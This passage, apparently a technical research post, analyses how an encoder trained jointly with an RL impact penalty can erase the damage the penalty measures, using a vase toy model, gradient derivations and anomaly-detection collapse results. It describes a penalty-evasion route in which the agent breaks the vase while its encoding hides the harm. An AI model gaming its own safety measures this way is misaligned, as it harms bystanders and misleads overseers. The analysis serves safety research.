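# How training an encoder together with an impact penalty can remove the features the penalty measures

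## Impact penalties computed on a learned encoding

In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to increase the total reward. This gives the agent no reason to preserve anything the reward leaves out. A side effect is a change to the environment that the task did not require and the reward did not count. One proposed remedy is an impact penalty, which designers subtract from the reward when the agent changes the environment relative to some point of comparison.

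An impact penalty requires a way to measure change. In a small grid world, it can compare the squares one by one. With camera images or a very large world, it may instead compare encodings, which are vectors of numbers that a learned function, the state encoder, produces from each observation. This can be a problem if the encoder keeps learning while the penalty applies, because training can then lower the penalty either by making the agent do less damage or by making the encoding omit the damage.

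### The vase and the baseline state

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that must get from one point to another as fast as possible, with a vase standing on the shortest path. The agent can take the shortest path and break the vase, or take a slightly slower detour and leave it whole. If the reward counts only speed, training favours the shortest path.

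Krakovna and colleagues use a second agent, which has to make an omelette, to explain why they choose a penalty over a prohibition. A rule against all irreversible change would stop the agent from breaking eggs, however much anyone wanted the omelette. If a penalty is subtracted from the reward instead, a large reward can outweigh the damage, but a small one, such as the reward for crossing the room a few seconds faster, cannot.

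The general form, which covers most of the proposals in the literature, comes from Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. In slightly simplified notation it is

R(s) − λ · d(s, b)

where R is the reward the designers specified, s is the current state of the environment, b is the baseline state, d measures how far s lies from b, and λ sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task.

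The choice of baseline state strongly affects the agent's behavior. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is also penalized for changes it did not cause. In a sushi restaurant that Krakovna and colleagues built as a grid world, an agent with this baseline takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. A second option is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing since the start. This removes the incentive to interfere, but an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt will collect the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. A third option is the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This removes the incentive to undo the rescue, but designers then have to simulate future steps to catch delayed damage.

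All of that work is about choosing the right baseline state b. It doesn't help if the robot's encoding omits the vase, because the baseline state and the current state pass through the same encoder.

### Where the encoder enters

The formula above takes states, but a robot with a camera has images. Comparing images pixel by pixel would penalize the robot for every shadow it moved. In 2017, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed measuring impact against a world without the agent. According to Lindner and colleagues, the pair warned that the distance should use a description of the state that is meaningful but not too detailed. In a chaotic environment, almost any action alters the small details. A penalty that counts them all penalizes every action about equally, so the agent does best by standing still.

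So the designers have a good reason to put an encoder E in front of the distance:

R(s) − λ · d(E(s), E(b))

The distance is now zero whenever E gives the same vector for both states, however different the states are. The designers want this for shadows, but for the vase it is a serious failure, and the formula doesn't distinguish the two cases. We therefore separate the measured penalty, which is computed on the encoding, from the actual damage, which is the change in the environment itself, whether or not it changes the encoding.

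More elaborate distances have the same problem. Krakovna and colleagues prefer one that averages, over all possible states, how much harder each has become to reach than it would have been from the baseline. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, so this distance penalizes it, and it penalizes breaking a hundred vases more. But if the distance is computed over encoded states, and the encoder merges "vase intact" with "vase broken", then breaking the vase makes no encoded state harder to reach and the penalty is zero.

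A different family of penalties asks what the agent could still achieve. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use this one, which they call attainable utility preservation:

R(s, a) − (λ / n) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

The designers pick n auxiliary rewards, which can be unrelated to the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward of kind i, with later reward counting for less, that the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued reward i as well as possible. Each term measures how much action a changes the agent's ability to pursue one of these rewards, compared with the no-op, the action of doing nothing. The absolute value bars make the penalty the same for gains and losses of equal size. In practice, a trained network estimates each Qᵢ.

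The penalty depends on the encoder indirectly, through Qᵢ, which depends on an auxiliary reward computed from the encoding. Turner and colleagues worked in SafeLife, a family of game worlds with billions of states, where random goals defined on raw observations would have taken far too much experience to learn. They instead trained an encoder to compress each observation to a single number and used that number as the auxiliary reward. They fixed the encoder before the penalty began to act. In runs with longer encodings, each auxiliary reward was a random weighted sum of the encoding's entries.

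In the extreme case, known as collapse, the encoder returns the same number c for every observation. The agent then collects a reward of c at every step, whatever it does. If each step's reward counts for γ times the one before, with γ below 1, the total is c + γc + γ²c + …, or c / (1 − γ), for every action, including the no-op. The difference between any action and the no-op is therefore zero, so the robot incurs no penalty even if it breaks every vase in the building.

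If the encoder loses only some features, an attainable utility penalty can still register some of the damage. For example, the encoder may drop only the vase, while the shards block a corridor to places that the encoding does show. The punishment is then nonzero because the shards change how much auxiliary reward the robot can obtain. A plain distance between the two encoded states would miss the shards entirely. This gives attainable utility some advantage, but only when the damage obstructs something the encoder still represents, and a broken vase often doesn't.

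### What was already known about representation

People working on impact measures noticed early that the results depend on how the agent represents the world. The forum post *Learning Impact in RL*, for example, suggests splitting an agent's predictive model into one part that learns how the world changes by itself and another that learns what the agent adds. Designers could then penalise the second part. Asked in the comments why the idea was unsatisfying for safety, the post's author first says that it "relies on having a good representation", and doubts that anyone could learn a good enough one and verify it. The scheme may miss impact if the representation fails to capture unobserved things or long delays. The author is also unsure that it improves on penalising impact in a learned representation space that was not trained to discover impact.

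The post raises a concern about representations that are poor to begin with, but doesn't consider that the penalty could make one worse. It ends by suggesting that the agent could learn to maximise its *potential* impact, to understand what it can do, while a conflicting objective minimises its actual impact. Training an encoder on the first objective would favour keeping the vase in the encoding.

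Human values also enter an impact measure through the choice of representation. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that designers can build in human preferences this way, or through the weights on the different options the agent could reach. She thought, without much confidence, that a separate impact term might still have an advantage over learning human values wholesale, because people can look at that part of the reward and interpret it. *Low impact*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, treats the question of which variables an agent should leave undisturbed as value-laden and fragile, and presents an agent that disturbs fewer variables in general as more promising. When a penalty is computed on a learned encoding, the encoder determines much of this delicate choice of variables. If the encoder keeps changing during training, the advantage Krakovna described also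 shrinks, because the penalty term is written the same way while what it measures changes.

One could require an impact measure to be independent of representation, so that two agents that describe the world differently but do the same things, with the same consequences, get roughly the same impact score. Such a measure would prevent the second way of lowering the penalty, because changing the encoding without changing behaviour would not change the penalty. A distance between encodings does not meet this requirement, and neither does attainable utility when the auxiliary rewards come from an encoder.

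Lindner and colleagues come closest to the problem of an encoder that changes. In discussing how coarse the features should be, they remark that an advanced system might benefit from changing its own features to predict better, and that designers would then have no control over how coarse those features are. A penalty gives the system another reason to change its features, which can push them in the opposite direction from prediction.

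### Changing the robot or changing the encoding

An encoder and a policy are usually neural networks, and what a network computes depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters to raise or lower a single quantity, the objective. Each gradient update calculates how much the objective would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that improves it. The update changes any parameter that the objective depends on, whatever that parameter is for, unless the designers have blocked the path between the two.

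Joint training means updating the encoder during the same run as the penalised policy, at least partly with the same objective. This is common and sensible in reinforcement learning generally, because an encoder trained alongside the policy can learn the features the task needs.

In an invented example of what can go wrong, the shortcut earns the robot 10 and the detour earns 9. One entry of the encoding represents the vase, and it equals w when the vase is whole and 0 when it is broken. The vase is whole in the baseline state, so breaking it creates a distance of w. λ is 5, and w starts at 1. We ignore the robot's own position because it adds the same amount on either route.

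| | Vase entry w = 1 | Vase entry w = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, vase broken | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Detour, vase whole | 9 | 9 |

A robot that starts on the shortcut scores 5. If the encoder is fixed, the robot does best by switching to the detour, which brings the measured penalty to zero and the score to 9. If w can change too, the robot can keep taking the shortcut while w shrinks to zero, which also removes the measured penalty but brings the score to 10. The highest-scoring combination is now the one in which the vase is broken. The shortcut beats the detour once 10 − 5w exceeds 9, which happens when w falls below 0.2. An engineer who inspected the encoding at that point would still find the vase weakly represented in it.

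These figures show where the optimum lies, but not that training reaches it. Gradient updates take small steps from wherever they start. If the robot has already settled on the detour, it breaks no vases and incurs no penalty, so the penalty doesn't push w in either direction. It pushes w only while the robot is still breaking vases, or when the robot occasionally breaks one while exploring. The outcome depends heavily on whether the policy or the encoder changes faster, and on what else in training relies on the vase entry.

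### Three reasons an encoding may lack the vase

The absence of a vase from an encoding is not enough to show that a penalty removed it, because the encoder may never have learned the feature. Perhaps it saw too few broken vases or had too little capacity. Turner and colleagues speculate that their one-number encoder may have been unable to represent a large number of different SafeLife levels properly. That limit would have existed even without a penalty.

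The encoder may also learn the feature and then lose it through disuse. Suppose the encoder trains only on getting the robot across the room. Whether a vase behind the robot is whole makes no difference to that task, so training does nothing to preserve the entry for the vase, and later updates can overwrite it with something more useful for navigation. This loss, too, can happen without an impact penalty.

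In the remaining case, the encoder drops a feature because doing so lowers the measured penalty. Joint training with an impact penalty adds this failure to the ordinary difficulties of learning a representation. It is more worrying than the other two because the penalty puts pressure on the encoder to drop whichever features register damage. An encoder may lose the vase through disuse and still represent the window. But if the robot keeps breaking both, a penalty that acts on the encoder creates pressure to drop both, and a larger λ, which designers might choose out of caution, increases that pressure.

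One way to tell the cases apart is to compare two training runs that both include the penalty in the robot's reward, but let it update the encoder directly in only one. If the encoding loses the vase in that run and keeps it in the other, the penalty removed it. Repeating the run with λ at zero is a less clean comparison, because the penalty also changes what the robot does. A robot that learns to avoid vases stops seeing broken ones, and its encoder may lose the distinction between broken and intact vases for lack of examples. No published experiment appears to have made the cleaner comparison in an agent with an impact penalty, so the reasons to expect the failure come from derivation and from evidence in related systems.

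## How the penalty's gradient changes the encoder

The derivation needs little more than the product rule. Suppose the robot breaks the vase with probability p, and the encoding registers a distance D whenever it does. Before the weight λ comes in, the expected measured penalty is p · D. A small change in the trained parameters changes that product by

D · (change in p) + p · (change in D)

A smaller p means fewer broken vases. A smaller D means just as many broken vases, each at a lower price.

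### The two terms

In the general case, let θ stand for all the numbers that training adjusts, in the policy and the encoder alike, and let τ stand for one complete run of the robot through the room. A run occurs with probability P_θ(τ), earns reward R(τ) and incurs a measured penalty D_θ(τ). Training raises the expected penalised return

J(θ) = E[R(τ) − λ D_θ(τ)]

where E is the average over runs. The parameters enter twice. They affect which runs occur, because the policy chooses the actions, and they affect D, because the encoder supplies the distances. To find the gradient, written ∇, one writes the average as a sum over runs, differentiates each product and uses the identity ∇P = P · ∇log P. The result is

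∇J = E[(R(τ) − λ D_θ(τ)) · ∇log P_θ(τ)] − λ · E[∇D_θ(τ)]

The part with ∇log P is the behaviour term. It makes runs with a high penalised score more likely relative to the others, and it uses only the penalty's numerical value. The part with ∇D is the measurement term, which holds the runs fixed and lowers the penalty assigned to them.

This split is standard. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, derive it for any cost whose parameters affect both the random sampling and the cost itself. Baxter and Bartlett (2011), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, give the same formula in a history of policy-gradient methods. If the reward also depends on the trained parameters, the gradient gains a term for the reward's own change. They mention that Baird and Moore used such rewards in 1999 to combine policy search with learned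 value estimates. The formula applies unchanged to impact penalties as long as D is differentiable, although none of this work concerns them.

The gradient has the same two parts in performative prediction, where a model's outputs change the data it later receives. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) estimates them separately. In performative prediction, the direct part is standard and the model's effect on the data is the addition. In reinforcement learning, the standard part is the effect on behaviour, and designers can easily overlook the direct part because most rewards don't have one.

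Both terms update the encoder. The behaviour term does so because the policy takes the encoding as input, and it may strengthen the vase entry if the robot has to detect the vase to steer around it. The measurement term favours any change to the encoder that brings the encodings of the current state and the baseline state closer together.

### What a stop-gradient removes

A stop-gradient passes a value on but makes the program treat it as a constant when computing derivatives. *Storchastic* (2021), a paper on automatic differentiation, defines it as a function whose gradient is zero, and notes that the libraries TensorFlow and JAX call it stop_gradient, while PyTorch calls it detach. If the designers apply it to D, ∇D is zero and the measurement term vanishes. The behaviour term still contains the value of D, so the robot still loses reward when it breaks the vase and can learn not to break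 it.

Much reinforcement learning code omits the measurement term even though no one decided to leave it out. When a program subtracts the penalty from the reward and stores the result as a plain number, no gradient can pass from the penalty back to the encoder. Schulman and colleagues hold the sampled costs constant in the behaviour term, and *DiCE* (2018) points out that this removes the costs' dependence on the parameters. The measurement term appears when designers put the penalty into the training loss as a differentiable quantity.

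A stop-gradient on the penalty removes only the measurement term when the program estimates the effect on behaviour through the probabilities of actions. Some agents instead differentiate through a learned model of the environment, so the gradient that steers the policy away from the vase passes through D. A stop-gradient on the whole penalty would block that gradient too. The designers of such an agent would have to block the update to the encoder's parameters while letting the gradient pass through the encoded state to the action.

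### A toy model with one vase

The gradient shows which way joint training pushes the encoder, but not whether the robot learns to avoid the vase before the encoder stops registering it. The toy model below works out which happens first for a single vase. The model is our own and is no substitute for an experiment on a trained agent.

The vase entry w works as before, but the distance is now squared, so a broken vase costs λw². The shortcut earns 0.2 more than the detour, and the robot takes it, breaking the vase, with probability p. An auxiliary loss, which is a training loss added to shape the encoding, pulls w towards 1 with strength β. For a given p, the encoder minimises

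(β/2)(1 − w)² + λpw²

The derivative of this is zero at

w = β / (β + 2λp)

The robot does better on the shortcut whenever λw² is below 0.2.

With β = 0.1 and λ = 1, training has two stable solutions. If the robot always breaks the vase (p = 1), w settles at 0.1/2.1, or about 0.048. The measured penalty is then about 0.002, roughly a hundredth of what the robot gains from the shortcut, so it keeps breaking the vase. If the robot never breaks the vase, w stays at 1. Breaking the vase would then add a penalty of 1 for a gain of 0.2, so the robot keeps taking the detour.

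The vase-breaking solution does better on the training objective, though. After the penalty and the auxiliary loss are subtracted, it scores about 0.15 and the careful solution scores 0.

An unstable balance point lies between the two solutions, at w ≈ 0.447 and p ≈ 0.062, where both routes score the same and the encoder's gradient is zero. If the encoder adapts much faster than the policy, w follows p, and a robot that initially breaks the vase in more than about 6% of runs eventually breaks it every time. If the policy adapts much faster and w starts at 1, the robot learns the detour while the vase entry is still large, so the vase survives.

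Equal learning speeds give a bad result here. Suppose one parameter sets p through the logistic function, which turns a number into a probability, and this parameter and w follow their gradients at the same rate from p = 0.5 and w = 1. By the time w has fallen below 0.447, p has dropped by less than two percentage points. From then on the shortcut scores better, so p rises.

Engineers already adjust these relative speeds to try to prevent collapse. *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that learns a predictive model of its environment. For this purpose, it combines a stop-gradient on the prediction target with an encoder that learns at 0.3 times the model's rate. A slower encoder would also help in the toy model if the policy finds the detour in time.

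### Why a larger λ can make things worse

The natural response to a robot that breaks vases is to raise λ. If the encoder is fixed at w = 1, this works, because any λ above 0.2 makes the detour the better route. Under joint training, the measured penalty at the vase-breaking solution is

λw² = λβ² / (β + 2λ)²

This rises with λ at first, peaks at λ = β/2 and then falls. At the peak, w is one half and the measured penalty is β/8. Well beyond it, w² shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/λ², so doubling λ roughly halves the penalty. With β = 0.1, the figures are:

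| λ | Penalty if w stays at 1 | w after joint training at p = 1 | Measured penalty after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.0125 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.048 | 0.0023 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.00025 |

The measured penalty at this solution never exceeds β/8, so it can reach 0.2 only if β is at least 1.6. Below that, no λ removes the vase-breaking solution. For a shortcut worth some other amount, β must be at least eight times that amount. Above 1.6, a range of λ values works. At β = 2, any λ between about 0.38 and 2.62 removes the incentive to break the vase, even after the encoder has adapted. At λ = 3, the incentive returns.

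This undermines a sensible way of tuning the penalty. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which introduced attainable utility preservation, suggests that designers can start with a large λ and reduce it until the agent does its task, which lowers the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough. The auxiliary rewards in those experiments were fixed, and under those conditions an excessive penalty is easy to notice. In the later SafeLife work of Turner and colleagues, where the encoder was also fixed, the agent became more conservative at λ = 0.5 and stopped moving entirely at higher values.

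Under joint training, an excessive λ could instead produce a robot that crosses the room promptly and has a tiny measured penalty. A designer who starts with a large λ and gradually lowers it would see a capable and apparently careful robot at the first setting, and stop there.

### Shrinking a feature and deleting it

With w at 0.048, the encoding still holds all the information about the vase. The entry is 0.048 for a whole vase and 0 for a broken one, and the next layer of the network can multiply by 21 to get back about 1 and 0. A classifier trained on the encoding could therefore detect broken vases. But breaking a vase adds very little to the penalty, because the penalty uses the raw distance.

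Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show how general this is for networks with two linear layers. Applying any invertible change to the hidden layer, such as a rotation or a stretch, and the inverse change to the next layer's weights leaves the output the same for every input. But it can change the distances between hidden vectors almost arbitrarily. In one demonstration, the hidden vectors for a set of items form the outline of an elephant, and the network still solves its task of placing the items in a hierarchy.

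The common networks built from ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, have a similar property. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) shows that multiplying a unit's activation by any positive s and dividing its outgoing weights by s doesn't change what the network computes. It does multiply the unit's variance and its contribution to a squared distance by s². The two versions of the network may still learn differently because, according to *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026), rescaling changes the relative speeds at which the incoming and outgoing weights change direction.

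All this exposes a generous assumption in the toy model, where the auxiliary loss pulls w itself towards 1. Many auxiliary losses don't do that. A reconstruction loss, for example, trains a second network, the decoder, to rebuild the observation from the encoding, and depends only on what the decoder recovers. If the decoder multiplies the vase entry by v, the quantity to minimise becomes

(β/2)(1 − vw)² + λpw²

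Training can now shrink w almost to zero while v grows to compensate, which keeps both terms near zero. Even a very large β no longer protects the distance.

In practice v can't grow forever. Designers often add a small charge on large weights, say (μ/2)v². Solving the model again at p = 1 gives a recovered signal of

vw = 1 − √(2λμ)/β

for as long as this is positive, and zero after that. With β = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, a λ of 0.1 leaves a signal of about 0.55. Once λ reaches 0.5, both w and v go to zero, and now the feature really is gone, since no later layer can amplify an entry that is always 0. The measured penalty still peaks at β/8, so the threshold of 1.6 stays where it was.

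Penalizing large values of v matters because a tiny feature needs a large multiplier. Braun and colleagues find a related limit: networks that tolerate noise in their parameters have much less freedom in how they arrange their hidden layer. Tolerating noisy inputs or having low error on new data does not restrict the hidden layer in this way. A robot's encoder may therefore have very low error in new rooms and still give distances that have little relation to the damage.

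### What normalising changes

If the problem is only that w shrinks, normalising the encoding can fix it. The usual method, standardising, subtracts each entry's mean over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a batch pairs each current state, in which the vase is broken, with its baseline state, in which the vase is whole. The vase entry is 0 in half of the examples and w in the other half. Its mean and standard deviation are both w/2, so the standardised values are −1 and +1. The squared distance between them is 4 for any w above zero, so shrinking w no longer reduces it.

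Scaling the whole encoding to a fixed length is weaker because it restores the encoding's size but leaves the vase entry as small as before relative to the other entries.

Implementation details can also let the encoder shrink an entry despite standardising. Most programs add a small constant, ε, to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, and many multiply the standardised entry by a trainable gain. If ε is much larger than the variance, the entry stays small after standardising, and a trainable gain can shrink it again afterwards. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested both in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, using encoders trained to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. A simple classifier using the resulting representation was right 70.85% of the time with plain standardising and 34.47% with ε = 0.1. When the standardising step included a trainable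 gain and offset, accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing among ten categories.

Standardising also requires each entry to vary, but the entries can do so without any of them representing a vase, and they can be near-duplicates of one another. Hua and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.99 between them. Whitening, a stricter normalisation that also removes correlations between entries, reduced the average to 0.00.

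Even whitening allows an entry to encode the wrong feature. Suppose the vase entry starts to mix in the level of daylight, which varies from run to run but is the same in the current state and the baseline state. If the vase contributes with weight a and the daylight with weight b, each with unit variance, the squared distance between the two states after standardising is 4a²/(a² + b²). With a = b it is 2, and with b three times a it is 0.4. Gradient updates can gradually increase the daylight's share until the entry encodes only the daylight. Whitening does not prevent this if no other entry already encodes the daylight. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026), which uses penalties on variance and covariance to prevent collapse, acknowledges that an encoding that has not collapsed can still fail to respond to differences that matter for the task.

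### The same weakness in attainable utility

A constant encoder makes an attainable utility penalty zero, and shrinking the encoding also lowers the penalty. If an encoder multiplied its output by 0.05, every Qᵢ would shrink by the same factor once the agent had relearned it, and so would the penalty.

The original penalty in *Conservative Agency* has a safeguard against this. Turner and colleagues divided the penalty by Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op), the total auxiliary reward available after doing nothing, to make it roughly independent of the size of the auxiliary rewards. Any factor common to all the auxiliary rewards therefore cancels. A constant encoder with a positive output still gives a penalty of zero, because the numerator is zero and the denominator isn't.

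The division doesn't protect against an added constant, either. Suppose there is one auxiliary reward, with Q equal to 10 after the no-op and 8 after breaking the vase. The penalty before weighting is 2/10, or 0.2. If the encoder then adds 1 to its output for every observation, with γ = 0.99, both values of Q rise by 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The penalty falls to 2/110, or about 0.018, even though the encoding has lost no information. This couldn't happen in the original experiments, because the auxiliary rewards were fixed random functions.

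It is less clear that gradient descent would find these changes. Separate networks usually estimate the Qᵢ. Changing the encoder changes the auxiliary rewards, but the networks' estimates reflect this only after they have trained on the new rewards. An ordinary gradient of the penalty doesn't account for that retraining. It reaches the encoder directly only if the Q-networks take the encoding as input, in which case it pushes the encoder toward encodings for which the current estimates differ less between actions.

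### Where the toy model could fail

Replacing the squared distance with a plain distance halves the threshold for β but leaves the pattern the same. The vase entry at p = 1 then settles at 1 − λ/β and reaches exactly zero once λ equals β. The measured penalty again peaks at λ = β/2, this time at β/4, so no λ removes the vase-breaking solution if β is below 0.8.

The assumption that the task has no use for the vase entry matters more. If shards on the floor slow the robot down, the task reward pushes the encoder to represent them. *JEPA for RL* (2025) relies on this kind of pressure. It describes an agent whose encoder could satisfy its prediction loss perfectly by giving a constant output, and one of its two remedies is to backpropagate the policy and value losses through the encoder. In the vase example, this would help against deletion. It would help less against shrinking, because the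 policy network can amplify a small entry while the penalty is still computed from its small value.

The careful solution may be less secure in practice than in the model. In the model, w stays at 1 when the robot never breaks a vase, but a real encoder that sees only whole vases may lose the entry through disuse. Exploration gives the encoder examples of broken vases, but it also lets the penalty reduce w. If the robot breaks the vase in 5% of runs while exploring, w falls from 1 to 0.5, and the measured penalty for a broken vase falls to 0.25, just above the 0.2 that the robot gains by taking the shortcut.

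In a real encoder, the parameters that control the response to broken vases also affect other features. Shrinking that response might damage a feature the robot needs for navigation, in which case the task's gradient would oppose the change. Or the same parameters might control the response to all broken glass, and a robot that breaks only vases in training could end up with an encoder that barely responds to a broken window.

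## Encoders trained to make their own distances small

Engineers have for years trained networks on nearly the same objective as the toy model's encoder. Much of that work is in anomaly detection, where a system trains mostly on normal examples and must then flag abnormal ones.

### Deep SVDD and the constant encoder

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, introduced a detector called Deep SVDD, short for Deep Support Vector Data Description. A network φ with weights W turns each example x into a vector, and training pulls the vectors toward a centre c by minimising

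(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (μ/2)‖W‖²

The second term is a small penalty on large weights. After training, a new example's anomaly score is its squared distance from c. The idea is that the network can bring all the normal examples close to c only by picking out the features they share, so an example without those features should land further away.

The network can minimise the distances more easily by outputting c for every input, which brings the first term to zero, its minimum. Anomalies then also map to c, so the detector cannot separate them from normal inputs. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse because the sphere that encloses the data shrinks to a point.

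Ruff and colleagues worked out which design choices make it easy for the network to give every input the same output. One is letting training move the center c as well as the weights W. If every weight is zero, the network gives the same output c₀ for every input, and training can then bring the whole loss to zero by moving c to c₀. To prevent this, they fix c before training, at the average of the network's initial outputs, and make sure it differs from c₀.

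Even when c is fixed, a network with bias terms can learn to map every input to c. A bias is a trainable number that a layer adds regardless of its input, so a layer with zero weights still outputs a constant, which later layers can turn into c. Ruff and colleagues therefore leave out the biases. They also avoid units whose output levels off at a nonzero value. If some feature is positive for every input, a large weight on it drives such a unit to its limit every time, and the next layer can use that constant output as a bias. ReLU units don't have this problem because their output levels off only at zero.

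These restrictions would be hard to apply to a robot. If its camera always shows the same part of its bumper at the same brightness, the network can use those constant pixels to create a bias. More importantly, an impact penalty has no fixed centre, because E(b) comes from the same encoder that is being trained. This resembles Deep SVDD with a trainable c, where setting all the weights to zero is optimal even without biases.

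### Does training actually get there?

The usual measure of these detectors is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal example. A fully collapsed encoder gets 50%, the same as guessing. Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD on two sets of labelled images, each with ten classes, treating one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies. With all its restrictions, Deep SVDD averaged about 94.8% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 64.8% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) over the ten choices of normal class.

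Chong, Ruff and colleagues restored the biases in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020). The anomalies were CIFAR-10 photographs with random strokes drawn over them, and the AUC was 85.1% with biases and 85.7% without. So training didn't reach the constant solution even though biases made it available, at least at a low learning rate and when keeping the best of up to 30 passes through the data.

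At learning rates ten and a hundred times higher, the encoder collapsed to a single point. This happened even in the standard version, which follows the restrictions, and in both versions that Chong and colleagues had designed to prevent collapse. Learning speed also decided the outcome in the toy model, though there the encoder's speed mattered relative to the policy's.

For the high learning rates, Chong and colleagues report scores from the best network before the collapse, which they picked using a validation set that contained anomalies. An engineer who had no such set and watched only the distance term would have seen that term keep improving.

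### Attempts to prevent the collapse

In one method that Chong and colleagues tried, the network must also predict a set of yes-or-no labels, drawn at random for every example at each training step. It can't learn these labels, so its loss on this task settles at the level of guessing. But each new draw pushes examples apart along a different direction, which works against a collapse to one point. On the CIFAR-10 strokes, this raised the AUC from 85.7% to 91.3%.

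Their other method penalizes the network when the variance of its outputs within a batch falls below a threshold. The results were mixed. With thick strokes as anomalies, the AUC rose from 70.2% to 80.8% on one set of photographs and fell from 84.0% to 78.5% on a set of paintings. In preliminary runs, a fixed threshold prevented collapse at high learning rates but could badly hinder feature learning. Chong and colleagues therefore lowered the threshold during training, but with that schedule the encoder still collapsed at the high rates.

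A reconstruction loss penalises the encoder for discarding information about the input. Hojjati and Armanfard (2021), in *DASVDD*, train an encoder and decoder on the reconstruction error plus γ times the squared distance to the centre. They allow biases and a trainable centre, and argue that collapse can't happen because an all-zero network reconstructs nothing. The average AUC was 97.7% on MNIST, against 94.8% for Deep SVDD, with 66.5% against 64.8% on CIFAR-10 and 92.6% against 84.8% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. When they raised γ to 1,000 in a test on CIFAR-10 ships, the distance term far outweighed the reconstruction term and the AUC dropped sharply.

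Their argument rules out a constant encoder, but not a tiny encoding that the decoder scales back up. The training curves are consistent with some shrinking, since the distance loss falls abruptly in the first few iterations, and after that the total loss is almost all reconstruction error. Hojjati and Armanfard attribute this to the centre's learning rate, which starts high and then decays, and that may be the whole explanation. Their anomaly score includes the reconstruction error as well as the distance, so the detector can still work if the distances become uninformative. An impact penalty computed only from distances would become uninformative along with them.

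Designers can also supply a few labelled anomalies. Deep SAD, an extension of Deep SVDD, adds to the loss the inverse of each one's squared distance from the centre, so a constant encoder that maps every input to the centre would have infinite loss. But the encoder only has to keep the labelled anomalies away from the centre, and could still map other kinds of anomaly there. *Deep Variational Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Daniel, Kurutach and Tamar, 2019) points out that no result shows how many labels are enough, and that the published Deep SAD experiments still kept the restrictions on the network.

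Both detectors start from an encoder already trained on reconstruction, and Daniel and colleagues also conclude that this pre-training accounts for most of Deep SAD's performance. When they cut it from 150 passes through the data to 10, the AUC on CIFAR-10 was 59.8% with no labelled anomalies and 56.9% with the largest share of them. The scores varied by about ten points between runs, so the drop means little, but the labels clearly didn't help.

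Gui, Wu and Fan (2021), in *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection*, started from a much better encoder, a large network already trained on ordinary photographs. They warn that fine-tuning such a network with the Deep SVDD loss shrinks all its features to the centre. Their method keeps the network fixed and trains a small module on top, with an added term that keeps the new features close to the old ones. The AUC on CIFAR-10 was 97.0%, compared with 96.6% without adapting the features, so nearly all of that performance came from features that the distance objective hadn't changed.

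Collapse is still a problem in this field. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists it first among the three main challenges for Deep SVDD. The paper's method uses labelled anomalies and trains the network to leave a wide gap between them and the normal examples. During training, the gap grows, but the normal examples still contract toward the centre.

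| Method | Average AUC on CIFAR-10 | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD (Ruff and colleagues) | 64.8% | Fixed centre, no biases |
| Reconstruction loss (Hojjati and Armanfard) | 66.5% | Different network; reconstruction error is part of the score |
| Random labels (Chong and colleagues) | 68.6% | Pretrained network; Deep SVDD scores 67.9% in the same setting |
| Labelled anomalies and a gap (Yang and colleagues) | 83.4% | Trains on 10% of the abnormal data |
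| Constrained pretrained features (Gui and colleagues) | 97.0% | Large pretrained network; 96.6% without adaptation |

These figures can't be used to rank the remedies, because too much else differs between rows. The Deep SVDD image results that Yang and colleagues give match those from 2018, which came from a detector trained without anomalies. A low AUC doesn't prove collapse either, because an encoder can have widely spread outputs and still lack the features that separate a cat from a dog.

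Labels would also work less well against an impact penalty than they do in anomaly detection. In anomaly detection, the loss pulls some images toward the centre and pushes others away, so one encoder can do both. An impact penalty pulls together the encodings of a whole vase and a broken one, while a label that marks the breakage as damage pushes the same two encodings apart. The outcome depends on the weights of the two terms, as it did with λ and β in the toy model.

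### Slow feature analysis

Vision researchers have deliberately trained encoders whose outputs change as little as possible. When someone walks past a vase, the pixels in their view change quickly, but the presence of the vase changes slowly if at all. Slow feature analysis, which Wiskott and Sejnowski introduced in 2002, looks for functions of the input that vary slowly over time, in the hope that these describe objects and places rather than pixels.

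If yⱼ(t) is the j-th entry of the encoding at time t, and angle brackets mean an average over time, the method minimises

⟨(yⱼ(t+1) − yⱼ(t))²⟩

subject to three constraints:

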